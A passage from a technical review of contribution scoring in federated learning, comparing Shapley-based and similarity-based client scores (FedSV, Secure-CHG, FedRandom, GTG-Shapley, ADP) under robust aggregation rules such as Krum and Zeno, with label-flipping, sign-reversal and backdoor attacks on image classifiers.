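*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses Shapley values to decide which clients to exclude. All 20 clients take part in every round, which is too many to compute exact values, so the server samples orders in which the clients could arrive. It pairs each sampled order with its reverse, so a client that arrives early in one arrives late in the other. Unusually large and small contributions then tend to cancel, and the average converges sooner. The server can also stop evaluating an order once adding more clients barely changes the result.

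The server measures quality on its own test data, so FedSV needs a clean, representative validation set, a requirement that Otmani and colleagues criticise in some rival defences. They describe no validation set apart from the 10,000 MNIST test images, so they may have used the same images both to select clients and to measure the outcome.

Each client's reputation is a running average in which the newest value has weight 0.7. The server sorts the clients by reputation and finds the cut that makes the two sides as uniform as possible. If $C(a,b)$ is the sum of squared deviations from the mean among clients $a$ to $b$ in this order, the server excludes the lowest $j$ clients when

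$$C(1,j) + C(j+1,n) \le C(1,n) - \lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty for splitting the clients into two clusters. The server then applies ordinary federated averaging to the upper cluster. Unlike Krum, this method doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers.

$\lambda$ was zero in the experiments. Splitting a list in two never increases the squared deviations, so with no penalty the server excludes at least one client in every round, even if all the clients are honest. At least four of the 20 clients were malicious in these tests, so the results do not show how much these exclusions would harm a federation without attackers.

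Each client held only three of the ten digits, and the attackers reversed the signs of their model weights. Otmani and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 100 rounds for each setting. With 40% malicious clients, FedSV and Multi-Krum, when the latter was given the number of attackers, both had a loss close to that of plain averaging without attackers, while the median failed to converge. With half the clients malicious, Multi-Krum no longer improved the model, but FedSV still performed close to the attack-free run. FedSV kept at least 80% of the attack-free accuracy in every simulation.

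A robust rule such as Multi-Krum can also exclude honest clients' data. When the number of attackers had to be guessed, Multi-Krum's accuracy was lower with 20% malicious clients than with 40%. In the 20% setting, the attackers happened to hold half of the images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The honest clients with those digits sent updates far from everyone else's, so Multi-Krum never selected them.

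The comparison favours FedSV. With twenty clients, Krum's guarantee holds against at most eight attackers, so it does not cover the runs with ten. FedSV also had clean test data, which the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did not. FLTrust would have been a closer comparison because it also relies on data at the server. Sign-flipping is easy for an accuracy-based score to detect because it directly reduces accuracy. Otmani and colleagues call their results for backdoors and random noise "qualitatively similar" but give no figures.

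### Secure-CHG: a filter, a score and a trust value

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *Secure-CHG* to compute Shapley scores without a validation set. They were also concerned that distance-based rules weaken late in training, because all updates shrink as the model converges and a careful attacker's update becomes hard to tell from honest noise. Their system therefore works differently early and late in training.

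Early on, the server filters updates before scoring them. It first drops any client whose update has a negative cosine similarity with the mean update. It then compares the clients' gradients for the last layer of the network, which false labels affect most, and keeps a running average of how close each client is to the centre. Only clients above the first quartile pass, so this second filter removes roughly a quarter of the remaining clients whether or not anyone is attacking. That suits an experiment in which a fifth of the clients are malicious.

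Once the loss falls at less than half its recent average rate, the server switches the filters off and scores every client directly. It resumes filtering only if the loss rises sharply.

The score, CHG-Shapley, starts from a vector $x_k = h_k g_k$, where $g_k$ is the client's last-layer gradient and $h_k$ its "hardness", meaning the shared model's loss on the client's own data. Che and colleagues expect this loss to stay high for attackers, because false labels conflict with what the honest clients teach the model. The quality of a group is

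$$v(S) = \lVert \bar x \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} x_k - \bar x \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean over all clients. Because this is a quadratic function of an average, Che and colleagues could derive a formula for the Shapley value, and the server never has to build or test a group's model.

However, this $v(S)$ measures how close a group comes to the average of all clients, including the attackers, rather than how well a model works. In the one-parameter example, with equal hardness for everyone and a value of zero for the empty group, one attacker among three clients gets −0.30 and the honest clients get 0.20 each. With two attackers, the honest client gets −0.30 and the attackers get 0.20 each. Without a validation set, the method depends on an honest majority, as RFFL does.

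The server also has to trust the $h_k$ that clients report. According to the text, clients upload $g_k$ separately from the update the server averages, and no step checks that the two match. An attacker could send an honest gradient and a low loss alongside a malicious update. The pseudocode instead uses the update itself in the score, which would close part of this gap.

To set the weights, the server compresses the scores with a logarithm, subtracts 99% of the lowest, and removes clients that fall below half the average. The rest are rescaled into shares $s_k$ that sum to one. A long-term trust value follows these shares, and the server adds it to the current share:

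$$T_k(t) = 0.9\,T_k(t-1) + 0.1\,s_k(t), \qquad w_k = \max\big(0,\; s_k + \mu\,(T_k - \bar T)\big).$$

Here $\mu$ sets the influence of trust and $\bar T$ is the clients' average trust. The server does not use dataset size to calculate the weights $w_k$, which it rescales to sum to one before averaging.

Secure-CHG adds reputation where FLARE multiplies by it, so a client with a good history can keep some weight in Secure-CHG when its current score is zero. With ten clients, the average trust is 0.1. A client that has built up 0.15 and then starts attacking stays above average for three rounds, even if the score detects the attack at once. The threats Che and colleagues consider include an attacker that behaves well until it has earned trust, but they report no experiment with one.

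### What the filter and the score each contribute

The main experiment trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. The table gives averages over rounds 21 to 50. Attack success is the share of dog pictures that the model classified as cats.

| Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on dogs (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.5 | 19.5 | 47.1 |
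| Median | 60.5 | 28.0 | 34.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 61.1 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| FLTrust | 62.4 | 19.9 | 50.8 |
| Score only | 52.6 | 0.0 | 67.3 |
| Filter only | 61.3 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Krum and score | 61.3 | 48.2 | 20.8 |
| Secure-CHG (filter and score) | 60.5 | 49.9 | 18.8 |

The filter alone lowered attack success by 14 points, and adding the score lowered it by another 14. Without the filter, the score made attack success higher than it was with no defence. Che and colleagues explain that the attackers took over the early rounds and collected high contribution values. Their explanation is consistent with how the score works, since it measures closeness to the average.

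The Shapley value can also divide credit between the filter and the score, treated as two players. Together they lower attack success by 28.3 points. The filter's share is 31.3 points and the score's is −3.0, because the score raises attack success so much when used without the filter. For an operator who already runs the filter, the more useful figure is the further 14-point reduction from adding the score. Che and colleagues removed the score and the trust value together, so their results do not show whether using information from earlier rounds helps.

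The benefit of the score also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, combining the score with Krum halved attack success compared with Multi-Krum alone. On photographs of steel defects, attack success was higher with the same combination (53.9%) than with Multi-Krum (46.0%) or plain averaging (40.8%). Secure-CHG did best there, at 24.9%. On medical images, attack success was between 8.9% and 10.5% for all the methods, which is too narrow a range to say much about any of them.

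### Averaging, clean data and cost

*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly what work on marginal scores usually assumes. It defines a group's value as the drop in loss on a "trusted, representative validation set" after the server applies the weighted sum of the group's updates. If the server trains with the median instead, these values are measured on models it would never build. FedSV avoids this mismatch if it builds its group models by averaging, because it also averages the clients it keeps.

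The validation set has to be clean and broad. If it contains no cases of a rare disease, a hospital that specialises in that disease may appear to add nothing or even do harm. The server would then exclude the client whose data would help the model most. Whoever controls the validation set controls the scores, so the server's operator has to be trustworthy even if the clients are not.

Computing exact Shapley values soon takes too long, because each added client doubles the number of groups to evaluate. Cheng and colleagues needed 18,500 seconds, more than five hours, to value 16 clients exactly on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. At the same speed per group, valuing FedSV's 20 clients would take 82 hours. GTG-Shapley, which approximates the values by sampling, took 12.4 seconds for the 16 clients, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact one.

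Sampling still takes many tests. Under the bound that Otmani and colleagues use for independent orders, it requires $\sigma^2/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ orders, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a client's contributions, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. If contributions have a standard deviation of 5 accuracy points, keeping the error within 1 point with 95% confidence takes 500 orders, or 10,000 model tests per round with 20 clients.

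*Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores each client by multiplying its rescaled update by the gradient on a public validation set, instead of testing group models. This reduces the computation needed for aggregation by a factor of up to 450. The method still needs the validation set, and it scores each client separately, so two clients with identical data would both get full credit.

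### Why a backdoor can leave the score untouched

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the validation set, adding the attacker to a group can leave the measured accuracy unchanged. The attacker's Shapley value is then about zero, like that of an honest client with redundant data. If the attacker also trains on useful clean data, its value is positive.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes an attacker that taught a CIFAR-10 model to classify green cars as birds. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. The attacker found only 30 green cars in the dataset's 60,000 images, so a random validation set of 1,000 images would contain an average of 0.5 green cars, and misclassifying one would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

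Rejecting every client with low accuracy would not help either. In the same work, 28 of 100 participants submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, although the shared model had reached 91%. Uneven data and large training steps caused these drops, so a strict threshold would have excluded many honest clients.

Marginal scores did catch backdoors in some experiments. Cheng and colleagues made 30% of clients plant a pixel trigger in a handwriting model. Accuracy under plain averaging fell only from 84.5% to 83.2%, yet GTG-Shapley ranked a randomly chosen attacker below a randomly chosen honest client 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found backdoor clients by their low values, though less reliably when data was uneven. Scores can reveal attackers who do little damage because small losses of quality can add up over many rounds, and a ranking requires only a consistent difference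 between clients.

An attacker can try to remove that difference. According to *BaFFLe* (2020), a backdoor usually shifts the model's errors on one or a few classes unless the attacker optimises it to preserve performance on the validation data. Such optimisation is harder when the attacker cannot see that data, which is a good reason to keep the server's validation set secret.

Secure-CHG could in principle detect a backdoor that an accuracy score would miss, because it does not measure accuracy. In a test with a 3×3-pixel trigger, it lowered attack success from 23.4% under plain averaging to 9.4%. But hardness is a weak signal of a backdoor. Honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their updates don't train the model to ignore it. Once the backdoor works, the shared model fits the attacker's data well, and even an honestly reported loss would fall. Che and colleagues report no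 ablation for this attack, so the improvement may come mainly from the early filters.

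## The same clients scored under eight aggregation rules, without attackers

A client's Shapley value depends on the aggregation rule that builds each group's model. Geimer, Fiz and State tested how much the rule alone can change clients' scores when nobody attacks, in *Mitigating federated learning contribution allocation instability through randomized aggregation* (2024). They revised the study in 2025 and renamed it *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*. The revised version covers eight rules, four image datasets, three or five clients, three levels of unevenness and 70 random seeds, in more than 20,000 training runs.

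The intended setting is a federation of a few companies that expect payment for taking part. A company that earned less than it expected could blame the choice of aggregation rule and leave, taking valuable data with it. The server never used the scores in training in these runs, so reputation weights cannot explain any of the differences.

### How the study computed a client's share

Five of the eight rules combine updates by taking the same size-weighted average. Federated averaging applies the result directly, and FedAvgM adds momentum, which carries part of earlier changes into the current one. FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi treat the average as a gradient and adjust the step size for each parameter based on that parameter's history. The other three rules are the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

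Geimer and colleagues scored clients one round at a time, as Wang and colleagues had proposed. If client $i$ returns the parameters $\omega_i$ after training on $m_i$ examples, the model of a group $S$ under federated averaging is

$$\omega_S = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{m_i}{m_S}\,\omega_i ,$$

where $m_S$ is the group's total number of examples. The server tests every group's model on a validation set, which means seven models per round for three clients and 31 for five. It adds up each client's Shapley values over the rounds and divides by the total for all clients, so that the shares sum to 100%. A client that lowers accuracy can have a negative share, and another client's share can then exceed 100%.

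*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) calls this the multi-round Shapley value and assumes the server adds up the updates. That assumption holds for federated averaging but not for the median or Krum.

Changing the rule affects the shares in two ways. Each group's model changes even when the updates are the same, and clients start the next round from a different shared model, which changes their later updates. The study measures both effects together.

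### Dataset size as the ground truth

Geimer and colleagues judged the contribution shares by comparing them with each client's share of the data. They drew the data shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a whole into random parts. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the parts are. With three clients and $\alpha = 1$, every possible split is equally likely, including very lopsided ones. With $\alpha = 100$, each client holds about a third of the data, give or take three percentage points.

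Dataset size is a questionable ground truth, because extra data usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose model quality grows with the square root of the number of examples, and two clients hold 100 and 900. Alone they reach 10 and 30, and together about 31.6. The smaller client adds 10 on its own and 1.6 when it joins the larger one, so its Shapley value is the average, 5.8, or 18% of the total. It holds 10% of the data, so this exact Shapley value would be an error by the study's measure.

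Size also doesn't reflect whether a client's data duplicates another client's or covers something rare, which are the differences that make a Shapley value worth computing. An operator who believed size was the true contribution could pay clients by size and skip the calculation. Size is most defensible as the ground truth when clients hold similar data in nearly equal amounts, because any fair score should then give them nearly equal shares.

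Geimer and colleagues also used dataset size to choose the round at which they stopped counting scores. This probably makes the reported distances somewhat smaller than an operator without a ground truth could expect.

### Similar shares under most rules, but not under Krum

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with the most uneven split and two local epochs (two passes over each client's data per round). Lower values mean the shares were closer to the clients' shares of the data.

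| Way of setting the shares | Squared distance from ground truth (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values under the median | 3.30 |
| Shapley values under the trimmed mean | 3.48 |
| Shapley values under federated averaging | 3.71 |
| Equal pay for every client | 16.67 |
| Shapley values under Krum | 22.71 |

The median and the trimmed mean came slightly closer than federated averaging, even though it uses dataset sizes as weights and they do not. With three clients, those two rules are hardly separate tests, because a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is the median, and one that drops none is an unweighted average.

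Krum did worse than a scheme that ignores the clients' data altogether. For $n$ clients, the expected squared distance of equal pay from the size-based shares is

$$\frac{1-1/n}{n\alpha+1},$$

which is 0.1667 for three clients with $\alpha = 1$.

Changing the aggregation rule could change a client's share by up to 50% of the total reward. In the 2024 version, which used three clients and CIFAR-10, the largest differences involved FedYogi, but other rules still differed by more than 10%. FedYogi averages updates with the same weights as federated averaging, so changing how the server applies the average was enough to change the scores. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025), which includes attackers, also concludes that a client's score depends on the rule.

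Scores that a reputation layer collects under one rule may therefore not carry over to another. If an operator suspected an attack and switched from averaging to Krum, reputations could rise and fall even though no client had changed its behaviour.

### Why Krum's scores stand apart

Krum keeps only one client's update, so adding a client to a group changes the group's model only if Krum then selects a different update. If Krum never selects a client's update in a group of two or more, that update receives credit only in the group where the client is alone, even if including it in an average would have improved the model. The client's presence can still raise or lower a larger group's quality by changing which other client's update Krum selects.

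Three clients are also too few for Krum to make a real choice. Krum needs at least $2f+3$ clients, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers, so $f$ must be zero and each client's score is the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. The two clients closest to each other always tie for the lowest score, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. Blanchard and colleagues break ties by choosing the client with the smallest identifier.

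In a group of two, the formula adds up the distances to the $n-f-2 = 0$ nearest neighbours, so the scores are either undefined or both zero. The study ran on Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) shows that the current release avoids this problem by always counting at least one neighbour. Each client's score is then its distance to the other, so the two still tie. The code sorts the scores and takes the first, which normally belongs to the client that comes first in the list. With three clients, a tie-break therefore decides every group that has more than one member. With five clients and $f = 0$, it decides all ten pairs and all ten groups of three, or 20 of the 31 groups.

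The earlier one-parameter model, whose parameter starts at 0 and is best at 1, shows how much this can matter. Quality is again the reduction in squared error. Three clients with datasets of equal size send updates of 0.2 (A), 0.4 (B) and 1.0 (C). C's update is exactly right but lies farthest from the others, much like the updates from honest clients with rare digits that Multi-Krum ignored in the FedSV experiments. The table gives each client's share of the round's total gain.

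| Rule and order of the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, any order | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Krum, list A, B, C | −35% | 43% | 93% |
| Krum, list B, A, C | 2% | 46% | 52% |
| Krum, list C, A, B | −39% | 0% | 139% |

With the list A, B, C, Krum selects A from all three clients, for a gain of 0.36. C adds 1.00 when it arrives first and nothing when it joins A, B or both. It arrives first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.33, or 93% of the total gain. A gets a negative share even though the server uses its update, because its presence stops Krum from selecting a better one.

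The three rows for Krum differ only in the order of the list, yet C's share ranges from 52% to 139%. If the order stays the same throughout training, the tie-break favours the same client in every round, so adding up the rounds does not cancel the error.

Geimer and colleagues give the group formula only for federated averaging. For the other rules, they state that a group's model depends on the rule, so it is unclear how they handled pairs under Krum. They could have applied Krum separately to each group, as in the example. A server could also run Krum once on all three clients and credit only the groups that contain the winner. With the clients listed in the order A, B, C, A would then get 100% and C would get nothing. The server could instead train with Krum but average the updates when scoring groups, which would produce the first row of the table.

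The distance of 22.71 is therefore good evidence that the study's Krum scores had little to do with dataset size, but weaker evidence about Krum itself, because the convention for small groups could explain much of the result.

### FedRandom: averaging scores over rules

*FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2025) responds to these disagreements by treating the scores from different rules as noisy samples of one true contribution. It draws a rule at random in every round, because training once under each rule and averaging the shares would limit the number of samples to the number of rules. FedRandom chooses among federated averaging, FedAvgM, FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi, adds up the per-round Shapley values as before, and repeats the whole training run to obtain more samples. With five rules and $r$ rounds, there are $5^r$ possible sequences of rules.

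The tests used the same four datasets, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 10 or 100 and with two, five or ten local epochs. Nine seeds for each combination gave 324 scenarios. In each scenario, Geimer and colleagues compared the average of 30 FedRandom runs with the average of one run under each of the eight rules. FedRandom's shares varied less from run to run in 303 scenarios, and their average was closer to the size-based ground truth in 275.

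FedRandom usually improved accuracy modestly. In Geimer and colleagues' averages for the 36 combinations of dataset, $\alpha$ and epochs, the median reduction in distance from the ground truth is about 11%. They report a reduction of more than a third in half of all scenarios, but their averages show one that large in only three combinations, all on MNIST.

The choice of rules may explain part of that gain. The eight-rule average includes Krum, whose scores were far from the ground truth in the earlier study, while FedRandom leaves out Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. A fairer test would compare FedRandom with an average over the same five rules, or with federated averaging alone. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 1$ and two epochs, FedRandom's average distance was 0.214. The earlier study's squared distance for federated averaging, 0.0371, corresponds to an average distance of at most 0.193.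 The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different seeds and the earlier one tuned its stopping round, but it gives no sign that 30 randomised runs beat one ordinary run.

### A stable average and a true value

Averaging removes errors that vary at random around the true value. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that contribution scores contain such randomness, both from training and from methods that approximate the Shapley value. But FedRandom's results suggest this randomness is small here. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 100$ and two epochs, shares had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points across the eight rules and 0.5 points across FedRandom runs. Chance in training also affects FedRandom's runs, so most of the variation across the eight rules probably comes from the rules.

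Part of the drop from 5.7 to 0.5 comes from the method itself, because each FedRandom run already averages over many draws, one per round, and all its rules share the same weighted average. If these rules favour the same client, more runs will only make the error more consistent.

The most even splits are the best test because size is a reasonable ground truth there. The table gives average (unsquared) distances for CIFAR-10 with two epochs. The figures for equal pay come from the formula above with three clients. They are square roots of the expected squared distance, so they slightly overstate the average distance.

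| $\alpha$ | Eight-rule average | FedRandom | Equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most uneven) | 0.245 | 0.214 | 0.408 |
| 10 | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.147 |
| 100 (most even) | 0.349 | 0.342 | 0.047 |

FedRandom was clearly closer to the ground truth than equal pay when dataset sizes differed a lot. When the sizes were nearly equal, its distance from the ground truth was about seven times that of equal pay. The client with the largest error was off by 27 percentage points on average, although FedRandom's results differed by only about half a point between runs. On MNIST the distances at $\alpha = 100$ were smaller, between 0.108 and 0.118, but still more than twice that of equal pay. Errors this large and consistent cannot be due to chance, so averaging more runs would not remove them.

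An average over rules does have a precise meaning, even if it is not a true contribution. Among the properties of the Shapley value that FAU's *Evaluating client contribution in Federated learning* lists is linearity. If $v_k(S)$ is the quality that a group $S$ reaches under rule $k$, linearity gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(v_k) = \phi_i\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\Big).$$

The same holds for percentage shares if each $v_k$ is first divided by the total gain under its rule. The eight-rule average is thus a client's expected share if someone picks one of the eight rules at random, and FedRandom estimates the expected share for random sequences of its five rules. Adding or removing a rule from the pool changes the expected share.

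A federation could reasonably agree to base payments on such an average. No company would then gain by lobbying for the rule that favours it, although the extra training runs cost money. But an operator who trains with the median and pays by FedRandom rewards clients for their contributions to models that the server never deploys. FedRandom would also be a poor basis for excluding attackers. All five of its rules rely on a weighted average, which a single malicious client can control, and Geimer and colleagues tested it only with honest clients.

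## Two kinds of score under Krum and Zeno, with attackers present

Geimer and colleagues compared Shapley values in federations where every client was honest. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo and colleagues, 2025) compares a marginal score with a similarity score and includes runs in which one client attacks. In those runs, the similarity score ranked the attacker last under every aggregation rule, although its values changed with the rule. The marginal score did not separate the attacker from the honest clients under any rule.

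Pejo and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with five clients and repeated each setting ten times. They chose five because most scores shrink towards zero in larger groups, and because federations of companies are often this small. The server computed the scores but did not use them in training, so these runs can test whether a score depends on the aggregation rule, but not whether a rule stays safe when it uses the score.

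### FedProx, FedNova and Zeno

Besides federated averaging and Krum, the study covers three other rules. FedProx and FedNova are for uneven data, and Zeno is for malicious clients.

FedProx changes how clients train. A client that takes many steps on unusual data can drift far from the shared model, so FedProx adds a penalty for distance. Client $i$ minimises

$$F_i(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2,$$

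where $F_i$ is the loss on its own data and $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round. This "proximal term" keeps local updates closer to the shared model, as *FedImp* (2026) explains. The server then averages the updates as usual.

FedNova corrects for unequal amounts of training. If all clients make the same number of passes over their data, one with 51% of the examples takes about eight times as many steps as one with 6%. Federated averaging then counts size twice, because the larger client has a larger weight and usually also sends a longer update. FedNova divides each update by the client's number of steps, $\tau_i$, before averaging:

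$$u = \Big(\sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\,\tau_i\Big)\sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\,\frac{u_i}{\tau_i}.$$

The factor in front restores the overall step length. Neither rule protects against attackers, because a client can still send an update of any length.

Zeno is a robust rule with a contribution score built in. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server test each client's gradient $g_i$ separately on a few examples of its own:

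$$s_i = L(w) - L(w - \gamma g_i) - \rho\lVert g_i\rVert^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the loss on those examples and $\gamma$ is the step size. The first two terms measure how much the gradient alone would reduce the loss, and the last penalises large gradients. The server discards the gradients from the $b$ clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws its test examples after the gradients arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their gradients to them.

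Because Zeno has this outside reference, it doesn't need an honest majority. In one experiment, 12 of 20 clients sent the same reversed gradient, and plain averaging, the median and Krum all diverged while Zeno did not. The server tested each gradient on only four images per round. Xie and colleagues also allow for different clients being faulty in different rounds, so Zeno scores clients afresh each round and keeps no reputations.

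### GTG-Shapley and ADP

The marginal score in the study is *GTG-Shapley* (2021). It builds group models from updates the server already has, as Wang and colleagues did, but tests fewer of them. The server skips rounds in which the shared model hardly improves. In the other rounds, it samples orders in which clients join the group, with each client taking a turn at joining first. It stops going through an order once the group's model is about as good as the model from all clients. Pejo and colleagues measured quality by loss and built the group models with the aggregation rule under test.

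The similarity score, ADP, comes from FedAdp, a weighting method that *Fast-Convergent Federated Learning with Adaptive Weighting* (2020) introduced to speed up training on uneven data, without attackers in mind. It starts from the angle between a client's update and the combined update $u$:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{\langle u_i, u\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

ADP scores each client by the angle between its update and the combined update, using a nonlinear function that gives smaller angles higher scores. It needs no validation set, but the combined update depends on the aggregation rule. Krum uses a single client's update as the combined update, so the client it selects has an angle of zero.

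Pejo and colleagues shifted the scores to remove negative values and rescaled them to sum to 1, so an equal share is 0.200. With uneven data and no attacker, ADP largely followed dataset size. In the most uneven setting, a client with 51.1% of the data scored 0.556 and one with 6.1% scored 0.054. Switching from federated averaging to FedProx or FedNova changed each client's average score by at most 0.001. This is unsurprising for FedNova, which rescales updates without changing their direction.

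Pejo and colleagues nevertheless describe these differences as sizeable. They report a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 between ADP scores under FedProx and federated averaging, but the scores are so close, and vary so little between runs, that this figure is impossible. Their statistical tests find significant differences for four of the five clients, but with so little variation between runs, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

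The marginal scores in the same setting all lay between 0.176 and 0.223, despite large differences in dataset size. Pejo and colleagues take this as a sign that GTG-Shapley measures the quality of a contribution rather than its quantity. But scores would also cluster around an equal share if they contained little information, and the runs with an attacker make that explanation more likely.

### One attacker among five clients

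In the attack experiments, Pejo and colleagues split the data evenly among the clients and had one client either falsify its labels or reverse its gradient. The table shows the results for false labels, with the variation over the ten runs after the ±.

| Rule | ADP, attacker | ADP, honest clients | GTG-Shapley, attacker | GTG-Shapley, honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.188 ± 0.001 | 0.203 | 0.192 ± 0.041 | 0.191–0.222 |
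| Krum | 0.173 ± 0.001 | 0.200–0.211 | 0.198 ± 0.038 | 0.194–0.207 |
| Zeno | 0.172 ± 0.001 | 0.206–0.208 | 0.210 ± 0.039 | 0.186–0.209 |

ADP ranked the attacker last under all three rules, by a margin much larger than the variation between runs. The margin was wider under Krum and Zeno, probably because averaging includes the attacker's update in the reference. Suppose four honest clients send identical updates and the attacker sends one of the same length at right angles to them. The attacker's update is then 76 degrees from the average, but 90 degrees from an honest update selected by Krum.

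A threshold set under one rule may therefore fail under another. An operator who used Krum and excluded clients below 0.180 would catch this attacker, but would miss it with the same threshold after switching to federated averaging. Small or unusual clients make a fixed threshold even harder to set. The honest client with 6.1% of the data scored 0.054, far lower than any attacker in these runs. Pejo and colleagues did not test ADP on uneven data with an attacker present, so their results do not show whether ADP can distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

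When the attacker reversed its gradient, ADP again ranked it last under every rule. Under federated averaging, the attacker scored 0.145 and the honest clients 0.214. Even this clear separation would give little protection if the server used the scores directly as weights. If the honest clients send 1 and the attacker sends −1, the average is 0.60 with equal weights, 0.71 with the scores as weights, and 1 with the attacker excluded.

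GTG-Shapley gave the attacker that reversed its gradient 0.184 ± 0.042 under federated averaging, while the honest clients averaged 0.204. When the attacker used false labels instead, it had the highest average score of the five clients under Zeno, and one honest client scored below it under federated averaging and Krum. An operator who excluded the client with the lowest marginal score would often have removed an honest one.

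### Do robust rules raise the attacker's marginal score?

Pejo and colleagues note that GTG-Shapley sometimes gave the attacker a higher score under Krum or Zeno than under federated averaging. They suggest that these rules suppress the attacker's update so well that adding the attacker to a group does little harm. This explanation is reasonable, and the earlier one-parameter model, which starts at 0 and is best at 1, shows how it would work.

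Four honest clients send 1 and the attacker sends −1. Krum assumes two attackers and, as in the Flower code, always counts at least one neighbour. The first client in the list wins ties.

| Rule that builds the group models | Attacker's exact Shapley value | Each honest client's value |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.97 | 0.45 |
| Krum, attacker last in the list | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Krum, attacker first in the list | −1.40 | 0.60 |

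When the attacker is last in the list, Krum never selects its update in a group that contains an honest client. The attacker then does damage only when it is alone, and its score rises from −0.97 to −0.60. Zeno gives the same result if it always keeps at least one update. When the attacker is first in the list, Krum breaks the tie in its favour in every group of two, and its score falls. In all three cases, the attacker's score remains far below those of the honest clients.

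The increases in the study are too small to confirm this effect. Under false labels, the attacker's average rose by 0.006 with Krum and by 0.018 with Zeno, both less than half the variation between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, chance would produce an increase as large as Zeno's about one time in three. Pejo and colleagues' tests for the attacker's marginal score gave a p-value of 0.25 under both attacks, far above the usual limit of 0.05. They call GTG-Shapley "highly sensitive" to the aggregation rule, but by these tests only ADP's scores changed for every client.

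This does not prove that marginal scores are stable. With ten runs per rule and this much variation, a test would reliably detect only changes of about 0.05 or more, which is a quarter of an equal share. Pejo and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, its decay and momentum separately for each rule, so any difference in scores could come partly from those settings.

The study also does not rule out using marginal scores to detect attackers. Exact Shapley values separate the attacker easily in the example, and GTG-Shapley usually ranked attackers below honest clients in the backdoor experiment of Cheng and colleagues. The approximation's settings may explain the study's result. One of the study's three thresholds is 0.75, which is very large if the server stops working through an ordering of clients once the remaining gap in loss falls below it. A model that guesses at random among ten classes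 has a loss of about 2.3, and most rounds of training reduce the loss by much less than 0.75. In those rounds the server would stop before testing any client's update.

### Krum and Zeno outside their usual settings

Pejo and colleagues tuned Krum for two attackers among five clients, but that setting requires at least seven clients. With five clients and $f=2$, Krum's formula leaves one neighbour per client, so the rule selects from the closest pair. Two attackers that both sent −10 would be at distance zero from each other, and Krum would select one of their updates.

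Krum could still reject the experiment's only attacker because it had no accomplice to pair with. Group scoring is a bigger problem, as it was in the study by Geimer and colleagues. In groups of one to four clients, the formula leaves no neighbours, so the results for 30 of the 31 groups depend on how the software handles this case.

Zeno's length penalty $\rho$ was also unusual. Pejo and colleagues set it to 100 and call this a standard value, but Xie and colleagues used 0.0005 and warned that a large $\rho$ makes Zeno less sensitive to the loss. With $\rho=100$, the penalty lowers the score of a gradient of length 1 by 100, while reducing the loss can raise the score by only about 2.3 for a model that starts by guessing at random. Unless the gradients were very short or the code scaled them differently, Zeno mostly kept the shortest ones.

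Reversing a gradient does not change its length, so a version of Zeno that scores gradients mainly by length would be unlikely to reject a client that sends reversed ones. Xie and colleagues found that plain averaging performed surprisingly well when 8 of 20 clients sent reversed gradients. They attribute this to the normal length of those gradients, which means honest gradients can cancel them.

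### When most clients have bad labels

In another experiment, Pejo and colleagues gave the five clients increasing amounts of label noise, from clean labels for the first to completely random labels for the last. The table gives the ADP scores.

| Share of labels randomly reassigned | Federated averaging | Zeno | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.217 | 0.190 |
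| 50% | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.212 |

ADP ranked the clients exactly by label quality under federated averaging, FedProx and FedNova. Pejo and colleagues say ADP did well under every rule except Krum. But under Zeno, it ranked the clean client third, behind clients with 25% and 50% noise, while still placing the two noisiest clients at the bottom.

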